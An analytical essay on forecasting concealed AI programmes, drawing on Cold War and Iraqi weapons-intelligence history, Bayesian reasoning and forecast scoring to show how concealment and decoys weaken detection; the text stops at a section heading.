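# Forecasting concealed AI development: how well crowds, markets, superforecasters and analysts see what is hidden

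## What makes a hidden AI programme hard to forecast

Forecasting concealed AI development means putting probabilities on facts about AI that a company or government keeps from outsiders, such as the abilities of a model used only in-house or the existence of a secret state laboratory. The hidden event may already have happened, and the few people who know the answer may be trying to mislead everyone else, whereas most forecasting concerns events that everyone will eventually see, such as elections. Intelligence agencies have dealt with such concealment for decades, mainly over weapons, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

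Some parts of an AI programme are hard to hide. A leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and a large building with power and cooling to run them. Evidence of other parts, such as what the finished model can do, may exist only as files on a server. So the difficulty of a forecast depends a good deal on which part it is about.

### Four different questions

The easiest case to forecast is an unreleased model, which a known company has trained and may use internally but has not made public. Outsiders know that the company exists and how good its last few models were, so they can extend the trend. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to have a team that can predict what such models can do from their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from research and code, or from "indirect capability signals". With only indirect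 signals, the team would still be guessing, because it could not run and test the model as it could with the weights.

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the total number of operations, or FLOP. If the developer keeps that number private, outsiders have to estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their effective speed and the time they ran. If each of these figures could be off by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of eight. Companies used to disclose more about their training runs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list on the blog Noahpinion, notes that OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and recommends that employees of AI companies push for a return to that norm.

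Total chip production limits how large a secret stock can be. Analysts measure such stocks in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to an owning company. Investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. There is little evidence for a more precise estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that smuggling into China has likely reached a scale that significantly undermines US restrictions. Its first argument is that China has long smuggled American technology and penalties have been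 rare, which is a fair reason to expect smuggling but gives almost no help in estimating the number of chips. Large stocks can also build up without smuggling and without much public notice. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a *Financial Times* report that High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm behind the AI company DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, when no AI chip was more advanced.

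A covert project is an AI effort whose existence or scale its owner deliberately hides from other states or the public. A forecaster may not even have a name or location to start from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, puts the search for covert projects in a separate category from the monitoring of declared organisations and chips. *Plan A* (2026), a list of open problems from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed AI scenarios and has tried to model covert projects, reports that many on the team had different intuitions about them and that substantial uncertainty remains.

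Answering one of these questions correctly may help little with the next. A state could use 200,000 smuggled chips for ordinary chatbots, or run a secret project on chips it declared years ago. A forecaster's good record on company launches is therefore weak evidence that they can find secret laboratories.

### Concealment and deception

Concealment keeps true information from outsiders, while deception sends them false signals so that they believe something untrue. Intelligence writers usually call concealment "denial". Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, treat the two as distinct but intertwined in practice, since a cover story works only if the deceiver also withholds the real facts.

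The Soviet nuclear programme shows how far concealment alone can go. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes ten closed cities that appeared on no map. He also prints a letter of November 1945 in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asks to move the first plutonium plant to the shore of Lake Kyzyltash. At the original site, the plant would have needed cooling towers, with water at about 80°C, and their steam would have exposed it, especially in winter. The lake could cool the plant without towers. The main objection was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov was unconvinced because that part of the Urals has many lakes of similar shape.

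Deception can mislead analysts even when they have pictures of a site. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes how the Soviets disguised command bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, as research and development facilities, which led American analysts to misread their images of the sites. A US Air Force group worked out the bunkers' real purpose in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of images for anomalies and changes. Bruce also counts true information as deception when the sender has tailored it to mislead. A company that publicised only the tests on which its new model did badly would be practising this kind of deception.

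Both methods also apply to AI. On concealment, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections and similar methods would struggle to find data centres that are underwater, or otherwise hidden and well guarded. It also notes that a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations could be suspicious. If that claim were a cover story, observers could see the building, the chips and the power bill but would be misled about their purpose.

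### Who makes the forecasts

A crowd forecast is a median or weighted average of many people's probabilities on a platform such as Metaculus. These forecasters work mostly from public sources and earn points and reputation when a question resolves. Few of them have a reason to buy satellite images or visit a port, so their forecasts rely largely on information that other people have found.

Prediction markets reward forecasters with money rather than points. A contract pays out if an event happens, and observers read its price as a probability. Money can attract an employee who already knows the answer and would not take part for points. It can also attract the owner of the secret, who may accept a loss to push the price the wrong way. Traders also want their stake back reasonably soon, which is a problem for any contract on a secret that might last thirty years.

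Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in scored tournaments. They usually see the same public material as the crowd. Their advantage comes from practice and from being selected only for accuracy. That accuracy was measured mostly on questions that settled within about a year.

Analysts estimate hidden facts from evidence, either inside an intelligence agency or from public sources such as trade records and satellite pictures. Agency analysts may have intercepts and agents' reports that crowds never see, but they are less clearly rewarded for accuracy. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), written from inside the American system, notes that decision makers want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, and that once an analyst has committed to a view in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have a stake in keeping it. Watch office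 staff who are trained to look for one particular development tend to overestimate its probability. Intelligence officers also have an incentive to find deception, because they often take detecting it as a mark of sophisticated work.

The people analysts report to can have reasons not to know what is hidden. Between 1920 and 1926, an Allied commission checked whether Germany was keeping to the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. According to Godson and Wirtz, a British naval inspector told his German counterpart afterwards, "Not one word you uttered was true," and thanked him for putting it so cleverly that the Allies could believe it. An analyst who reported the violations accurately would have given the Allied governments a problem they preferred to avoid.

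### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose inspectors list ten suspicious buildings, and two of them hold secret data centres. Ana gave every building 20%, so her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gave 90% to the two real sites and 40% to the eight harmless ones, so his score is (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.13.

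Ana is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often the events happen. She said 20%, and two in ten sites were real. But she has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Ben discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because his probabilities add up to five secret sites when there were two. Ben's list is more useful to an inspector with time for two visits, while Ana's forecasts are more useful to a minister deciding how worried to be overall, even though her Brier score is worse.

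Rare events also make forecasting skill hard to measure. If two buildings in a hundred are real, a forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.02 but misses both. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on probability methods, met this problem when looking for a fair test. His *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* notes that in warning work the hypothesis that nothing will change usually turns out true, while the skill that matters is catching the occasional change without constant false alarms. Such changes are so rare that a test on current events would have to run for a very long time to collect enough of them.

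### Silence, alarms and decoys

That research used the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which the revised odds of a claim equal its prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

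Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that a state has a covert AI project. A monitoring system sounds an alarm with probability 70% if the project exists and 5% if it does not. These numbers are invented, and how often monitors would really find such a project is disputed. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 have a project, and the system raises 70 correct alarms and misses 30 projects. Among the other 900, it raises 45 false alarms and stays silent on 855. An alarm therefore raises the estimate from 10% to about 61% (70 of 115 alarms are correct), and silence lowers it to about 3.4% (30 of 885 silent cases have a project). The likelihood ratio is 70/5, or 14, for an alarm and 30/95, or about 0.32, for silence.

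The actor can attack either number. Better hiding might halve the detection rate to 35%. Decoys might raise the false-alarm rate to 20%.

| Situation | Alarm if project exists | Alarm if none exists | Estimate after silence | Estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 70% | 5% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Concealment | 35% | 5% | 7.1% | 44% |
| Decoys | 70% | 20% | 4.0% | 28% |
| Both | 35% | 20% | 8.3% | 16% |

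When a project is well hidden, a year without alarms is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist, and lowers the forecaster's estimate only from 10% to 7.1%. Decoys hardly change what a quiet year implies, but they make alarms much less informative. An alarm that would have raised the estimate above 50% without decoys now raises it only to 28%. If an actor both hides the project well and uses decoys, the estimate stays between 8% and 16% whatever the monitors report, close to the original 10%.

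Decoys weaken alarms as evidence only if they also set off alarms when no project exists. If a state plants them only once it has something to hide, alarms become more common when there is a project, so an alarm is good evidence of one even if it points to the wrong building. The state therefore has to cause false alarms before it has a project. Heuer describes a military version called "cry wolf", in which a state provokes its opponent's watch office into several alerts while planning no attack, so that the office treats later alerts more sceptically. A country with many large, legal data centres may get some of this effect without planting decoys.

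Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. The 70% in the example is a guess about how well somebody else hides things. For any suspected plan, Heuer advises the analyst to ask what observable consequences it would have, how likely it is that anyone could observe them, and what follows if nobody has. People are bad at allowing for missing information. In an experiment he cites, researchers gave one group a full diagram of what could go wrong in a complex system and another group a diagram with parts missing. Even experts in the field failed to notice the gaps, and their judgments suffered.

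Forecasters can also go wrong by refusing to count silence as evidence against a hidden project. If they assume that a competent state would hide a project perfectly, they set the detection rate to zero. In the example, silence then raises the estimate slightly, from 10% to 10.5%, and further silence can never lower it. Heuer likewise warns that once an analyst assumes deception, almost any evidence fits and the hypothesis becomes nearly impossible to disprove. Bruce describes how this happened at the CIA, where the defector Yuri Nosenko was under suspicion for a decade as part of a supposed Soviet "master plot". The excesses of those years, under the counterintelligence chief James Angleton, left senior officers hostile to later, better-founded warnings about deception.

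Simple multiplication can mislead when evidence arrives in series, because the pieces are usually not independent. Two years without any sign of a project would cut the estimate from 10% to about 1.1% if each year were an independent test. But a project hidden well enough to escape notice this year will probably escape notice next year by the same means, so the second year of silence adds little. Alarms can also lose force. Zlotnick imagines a large power that has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks. By the time its troops move to the border, the analyst has already split "no invasion" into "no pressure" and "heavy pressure short of invasion", and has ruled out the first. Troop movements are almost as likely if the power is only applying heavy pressure as if it is going to invade, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The AI equivalent would be a state that is openly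 building data centres as fast as it can. Another big building with its own power supply is then about as likely without a secret project as with one.

Finally, an analyst can count a prior belief twice when weighing a report of doubtful reliability. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, refugees told American intelligence that they had seen objects resembling missiles near Havana. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would doubt the refugees for that reason. The prior would then serve both as the starting point and as grounds for dismissing the evidence against it. Zlotnick also observes that evidence seldom proves one hypothesis and mostly just shifts the probabilities, so small errors of this kind can add up.

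### A record made of secrets that came out

Forecasters' track records may not show how well they predict hidden programmes, because the records can include only secrets that eventually came out, and those may well have been easier to forecast.

Imagine twenty covert projects. Eight leave traces. Forecasters notice, give each of them 70%, and in time the same traces bring out the truth. The other twelve leave almost nothing, forecasters give them 10%, and nobody ever learns better. On the eight known cases the Brier score is 0.09, which looks very good. On all twenty it would be 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. If a forecasting platform closes the twelve as "no" for lack of evidence, the published score actually improves to 0.04, because each miss now counts as a near-perfect forecast. (There are proposals for scoring questions that never settle, but they do not recover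 the missing truth.)

That bias makes forecasters look better than they are. Another makes them look worse, because failures attract more attention than quiet successes. The CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, by the political scientist Richard Betts, reports his point that successes are difficult to measure, unlike disasters, which are unambiguous. Trujillo, in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, concludes from Betts that nobody can measure the ratio of failures to successes.

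The best-known figures on deception are weakened by selection, because they come from episodes that historians found worth writing up. Heuer reports Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, in which deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it. Heuer also says that successful deceptions get studied more than cases in which people saw a deception that was not there. In one such mistake, Israeli military intelligence judged in November 1977 that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Whaley also found ten occasions on which detailed attack plans reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five fake sets and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as fakes. This sample is small, but selection explains its result less easily, because it includes both genuine and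 fake plans.

Studying only failures can also distort the advice drawn from history. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that analysts had discounted concrete signs of preparation in each. He recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer objects that Ben-Zvi left out cases in which analysts saw alarming signs and correctly attributed them to manoeuvres or bluff. Giving the signs more weight would have caused more false alarms in those cases, and nobody can estimate how many from five attacks that did happen.

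How much of this matters depends on the question. Companies release many of their models within months, so forecasts about unreleased models can later be checked fairly completely. Prosecutions and leaks reveal some chip smuggling. A covert state project might stay secret for decades, and it is even harder to confirm that no such project exists. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that nobody could rule out a hidden facility with full confidence, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult to conceal.

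## American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes

American intelligence has forecast other countries' nuclear programmes since the 1940s, when its main targets were Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Researchers can check many of these forecasts, because they are now public and historians know roughly what most of the programmes were doing at the time. The best-known forecast, about the Soviet Union, was wrong by almost four years.

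### The Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how that forecast changed. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical office of what became the CIA, expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and called such projections "at best educated guesswork". By December 1947 its analysts doubted that the Soviets would have a bomb before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. ORE repeated that projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb.

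So the estimate got worse as analysts worked on it. They acknowledged in the memorandum that nothing learned since December had changed the argument, and that they still had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. They had learned that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than they had thought, so they raised the number of bombs they expected by 1955, but they did not change the expected date of the first one.

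General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, estimated that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. Vince Houghton, in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves consulted the industrialists who had built his plants. In June 1945 Union Carbide's vice president said the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, including five to develop its filters. The president of DuPont said they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like Hanford, assuming they had the basic plans. Groves came away more confident of his own estimate. The Soviets took the plutonium route, had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and tested a bomb four years and three months later, close to DuPont's estimate.

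### Why the estimate was wrong

ORE's analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. Soviet security soon made that impossible, so they turned to what they thought they could measure, mainly uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore containing at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. Western governments also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviets back, even with help from spies or captured German scientists.

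There was good evidence against this. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for separating uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

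In its report of 1 June 1947, ORE acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But it argued that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the Soviets had enough metal for a very small pilot reactor at most. In July a source supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium, bound for a known uranium plant near Moscow. Later that year CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable for making uranium, but the estimated date of the first Soviet bomb still slipped to 1953.

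The reserve figures came from prewar geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The analysts based their forecast on the belief that uranium was scarce, then used that belief to reject evidence against the forecast, which looks like the double counting that Zlotnick described. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, later suggested that a deception programme had misled the Americans, but Steury thinks their trust in the surveys is enough to explain the mistake.

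The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In the June 1947 report they placed the Soviets where the Americans had been in December 1942, assumed as a worst case that they would progress at the American rate, and arrived at January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested about four months before that, so the worst case was far closer than the date the analysts thought most probable. A second country can go faster than the first because it knows that the bomb will work. The Soviets could also read the official American history of the project, published in 1945, and they had German specialists and spies. Burr (2009), introducing a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that espionage saved them a year or two. By that estimate they would have tested in 1950 or 1951 without it, so spying accounts for at most about half of the error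 in the most probable date.

In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton blames the American failure to foresee the Soviet test of 1949 on the break-up of the centralised wartime intelligence effort, which had correctly found that Germany was far from a bomb. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues doubt this in *Book Review Roundtable*, because the Americans learned the truth about Germany by capturing its scientists and laboratories, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Gallagher adds that several scientists and diplomats had said in 1945 that the Soviets could test by 1949, and that officials who wanted to keep the American monopoly shut such people out of the debate. Guesses ranged from four years to Truman's "never", so at least one was likely to be about right, but the scientists who had built the American bomb were better placed than most to judge how hard each step would be.

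Low priority probably contributed as well. ORE wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

### Alert number 112

On 3 September 1949, the filters of a US weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles from a nuclear test that the Soviets had not announced. According to Burr, this was the 112th alert from a detection system that had begun routine operation only that spring. The previous 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes, so one more alert was weak evidence of a test. The Air Force therefore sent up more flights, the Navy analysed rainwater, and several laboratories examined the debris. They established that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

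ORE's analysts were so cut off from this work that on 20 September, three weeks after the test, they issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, then told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate. The committee's chairman read out the other date, mid-1953. The CIA had put no probability on either date, so there was no agreed way to measure the error.

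### Scoring the later estimates

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) measures how often American intelligence analysts were right about whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons or would go on to seek them. The judgments come from seven National Intelligence Estimates issued between 1957 and 1966. These estimates were the agreed judgments of the US intelligence agencies and normally covered the next ten years. Miller counted a judgment as correct if the analysts had put the odds of an event above 50% and it happened, or below 50% and it did not. The online appendix lists 199 testable judgments and another 54 that were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

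Close to 80% of the testable judgments were correct, but the early ones were much worse than the later ones.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| All testable judgments | 49% correct (of 43) | 87% correct (of 156) |
| Judgments that a country was seeking the bomb or would | 44% correct (of 32) | 84% correct (of 51) |
| Judgments that it was not or would not | 64% correct (of 11) | 88% correct (of 105) |
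| Brier score for countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958 | 0.52 | 0.065 |

Calibration also improved. Events that the analysts treated as certain happened in 6 of 14 cases in the 1950s and 29 of 31 in the 1960s. Some of the gain came from predicting "no" more often, which is usually correct for nuclear weapons. But "yes" predictions also became almost twice as accurate, so general scepticism cannot explain all of the gain.

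Miller attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from their early failures. It was concentrated in the countries that they had identified as targets in 1958, and was small and statistically uncertain elsewhere. The evidence fits rival explanations less well. Spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they photographed countries such as China, India and Israel, whereas the estimates improved for the European allies and Japan. Turnover on the board that supervised the estimates also fits poorly, because the board had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958, while accuracy rose from 56% to 92% between those years. The analysts also did not become vaguer, since the share of unscorable judgments was slightly higher in the 1950s than later.

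These numbers are encouraging, but the 199 judgments are less varied than their number suggests. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, and a correct view of either country would have been counted as correct in repeated estimates. The seven countries that analysts repeatedly misjudged in the 1950s and then got right were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. All were democracies, and most were American allies. It is probably easier to learn that a country like Belgium does not want nuclear weapons than to learn what a closed rival is doing.

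### Too many bombs or too few

Other studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation* (Schneider 2020) compares 12 declassified American assessments of worldwide proliferation, written between 1957 and 1991, with what happened. Eight strongly overestimated the number of states that would pursue or acquire the bomb, and three slightly underestimated it. But Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority in 2018, reports that since the 1960s underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass used government archives and declassification requests to compare American, British, West German and East German intelligence on Cold War nuclear programmes. This research also produced a Princeton dissertation, *The Half-Lives of Others* (2017).

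Separating the two questions resolves most of the conflict. Schneider mainly asks whether states will seek or get the bomb. Between 40 and 50 countries could build one, about 35 have at some point taken steps towards it, and ten have ended up with an arsenal. Schneider argues that when analysts lack good evidence of a government's intentions, they judge by its capabilities instead, and so predict too many nuclear states. Good evidence of intentions makes overestimates less likely.

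Bollfrass's ratio applies to estimates of how far a country has got. When a programme already exists, the analyst's main problem is missing information. A hidden enrichment plant or an unknown uranium mine means the programme is more advanced than it looks, as in the Soviet case. The ratio also describes only the errors. Bollfrass finds that well over 90% of American and British estimates were correct. If the ratio held for those two countries alone, 1,000 estimates would include fewer than 100 errors, about nine in ten of them underestimates. The overestimate that people remember, Iraq in 2003, was an exception.

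In a smaller disagreement, Schneider finds that American intelligence went back to overprediction in the mid-1970s, while Miller scored the 1974 estimate and found 89% of its judgments correct. Both can be right. For example, if 4 of 40 countries go on to seek the bomb, and analysts had named those 4 and 4 others, the analysts were right about 36 of the 40, or 90%, but predicted twice as many nuclear aspirants as there were.

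Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) compares American estimates with outcomes programme by programme. An early conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and finds overestimates much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine report on Montgomery's work, the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in 9 of the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Because these programmes existed, the two-question answer does not resolve the direct conflict between this finding and Bollfrass's.

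Part of the difference may come from what each study counts. If a researcher gives each country one verdict, a single notorious exaggeration can outweigh years of accurate reports, but the accurate reports dominate if each estimate is counted separately. The choice of countries also matters, because several of the 16, such as Libya and Iraq, never finished a bomb, and any forecast that took their programmes seriously can look exaggerated afterwards. Montgomery's own explanation is that estimates tend to follow policy. American warnings about North Korean uranium enrichment, for example, grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. Neither study settles whether estimates of a hidden programme's progress are more likely to be too high or too low, so forecasters should be wary of automatically raising them.

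### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Missing evidence is sometimes informative. During the Second World War, the editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, held back papers relevant to the bomb because they feared that German scientists would use them. The papers appeared only in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's profile of him. He knew what the journals ought to contain because in 1940 he had helped to discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without an outside trigger. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

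The inference was sound because papers had stopped appearing on one promising subject but not on the others. War work might have reduced the number of physics papers in general, but it would hardly have produced that pattern, so the gap was strong evidence of a secret project. American analysts after the war could infer much less from missing work on nuclear physics, because by March 1948, according to CIA field reports, the Soviets were releasing nothing of value in any science.

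Flerov could not tell from the gap in publications how far a project had got. According to the encyclopaedia article *Georgy Flerov*, he pointed to the same silence in Britain and Germany, but the German programme was still doing basic research in the spring of 1945. Moscow also had evidence besides his letter, since Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*.

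A forecaster applying Flerov's method to AI would look for a subject on which a group stopped publishing while it continued to publish on others. Even that would be weaker evidence than it was in 1942, because AI companies also withhold valuable methods for commercial reasons.

### What carries over to AI

AI development most closely resembles a nuclear programme in its industrial footprint. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, because it needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. The weapon itself can be built in small laboratories, where the work is hard to observe. A large cluster of chips is similarly hard to hide, unlike a better training method. Finding a large site does not ensure an accurate assessment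 of the programme, however. In Bollfrass's data, assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for this.

Advanced AI chips, like high-grade uranium in the 1940s, come from few suppliers, so analysts can again try to set an upper limit on how much a rival could have. The limit for chips is better founded because it is based on factory output rather than old surveys of underground deposits. But it could also be wrong if analysts missed a source, and those who trusted it too much might dismiss a modern equivalent of the calcium shipments. Bollfrass also found that assessments of import-heavy programmes were usually less accurate, even though supply chains ought to be easier to follow than domestic production. The United States and Britain watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buying equipment abroad and still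 underestimated Pakistan's progress, so estimates of smuggled chips may also be unreliable.

Nuclear analysts also had international inspections to draw on, and AI has no comparable system. Assessments tended to be better where inspections were stricter, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites.

The largest difference from AI development is that a bomb test leaves debris. ORE's estimate was wrong by the end of August 1949, and this was public knowledge within four weeks. Training a powerful model in secret leaves no such debris, so an estimate that a state is years away from having one could go uncorrected long after it became false. The nearest nuclear equivalents are Israel and South Africa, which built weapons without revealing them. In Miller's data, 9 of 11 American judgments about Israel were correct, as was 1 of 3 about South Africa. Those samples are tiny,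 and Israel is one of the few countries on which accuracy fell after 1958.

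## Soviet germ weapons and Iraqi arsenals: analysts facing deception

A germ-weapons programme needs no uranium or plutonium plant and can do most of its work in ordinary laboratories and drug factories, so a government can hide it more easily than a nuclear one. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme for about fifteen years. Iraq hid much of a nuclear programme until 1991, then abandoned it and destroyed its stocks of chemical and germ weapons, but few people outside the country believed this. Western analysts underestimated both hidden programmes. By 2002 they were overestimating Iraq's weapons, partly because they remembered how badly Iraq had fooled them before.

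| | Soviet germ weapons, to 1989 | Iraq's nuclear programme, 1990 | Iraq's weapons, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Pictures of military sites, émigrés' reports, a suspicious anthrax outbreak | No sign of a coordinated bomb programme | Past programmes, gaps in Iraq's accounts, imported tubes, one main source on germ weapons |
| Deception | Civilian drug-making as cover, a false story about the outbreak | Hidden plants and purchases | Years of lies about old programmes, then obstruction of inspectors |
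| Inference | A military programme, much smaller than the real one | No bomb before the late 1990s | Active germ, chemical and nuclear programmes |
| What exposed the error | Defectors | Defectors and inspections after the Gulf War | Searches after the 2003 invasion |

### Germ weapons in civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed germ weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Biopreparat also made real vaccines and antibiotics, which made much of its cover story true.

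Western agencies had some evidence of Soviet germ weapons. They knew of several military laboratories, and in April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with one of these laboratories. American officials suspected a leak. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 it sent medical officials to the United States to defend this explanation. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on germ weapons, found the explanation plausible.

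Meselson later led the team that disproved the bad-meat explanation. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

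But even the analysts who were right about Sverdlovsk had learned little about Biopreparat, because the leak came from an army laboratory. The civilian network became visible only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied doing any weapons work. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), an employee at the Vector institute in Siberia then let slip to a British inspector that the institute was working with smallpox, which was supposed to exist in only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta. Alibek, who had helped to run the cover-up, defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

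Pasechnik revealed more about the programme's scale than years of satellite pictures had. A state could hide an AI project the same way, inside companies that sell real products. Visitors would see commercial work, and finding the secret part would probably take an insider.

### The Iraqi programme that analysts missed

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, written in 2005 by a presidential panel under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reports that analysts reached this judgment because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. Not detecting a programme is good evidence that none exists only if analysts would probably have detected one, and they had missed the one Iraq had.

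After the Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed that Iraq had been pursuing several uranium enrichment methods at once. One was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and most Western experts considered obsolete. Iraq had also built four test centrifuges with foreign help. American agencies concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

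Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons industry, had nuclear documents and equipment moved around the country to keep them from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). When inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment components in early summer 1991, it admitted to large enrichment programmes but still did not declare all of its centrifuge work. Fuller disclosure came only after Kamil defected in 1995 and the inspectors received a large number of documents.

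By then, though, Iraq had little left to hide. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq's capability had essentially ended in 1991. In a retrospective quoted by the SASS Institute (2012), the CIA later conceded that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate". CIA analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed. According to Time's summary of the agency's explanation, the CIA believed Saddam Hussein was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

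### How the reasoning closed up

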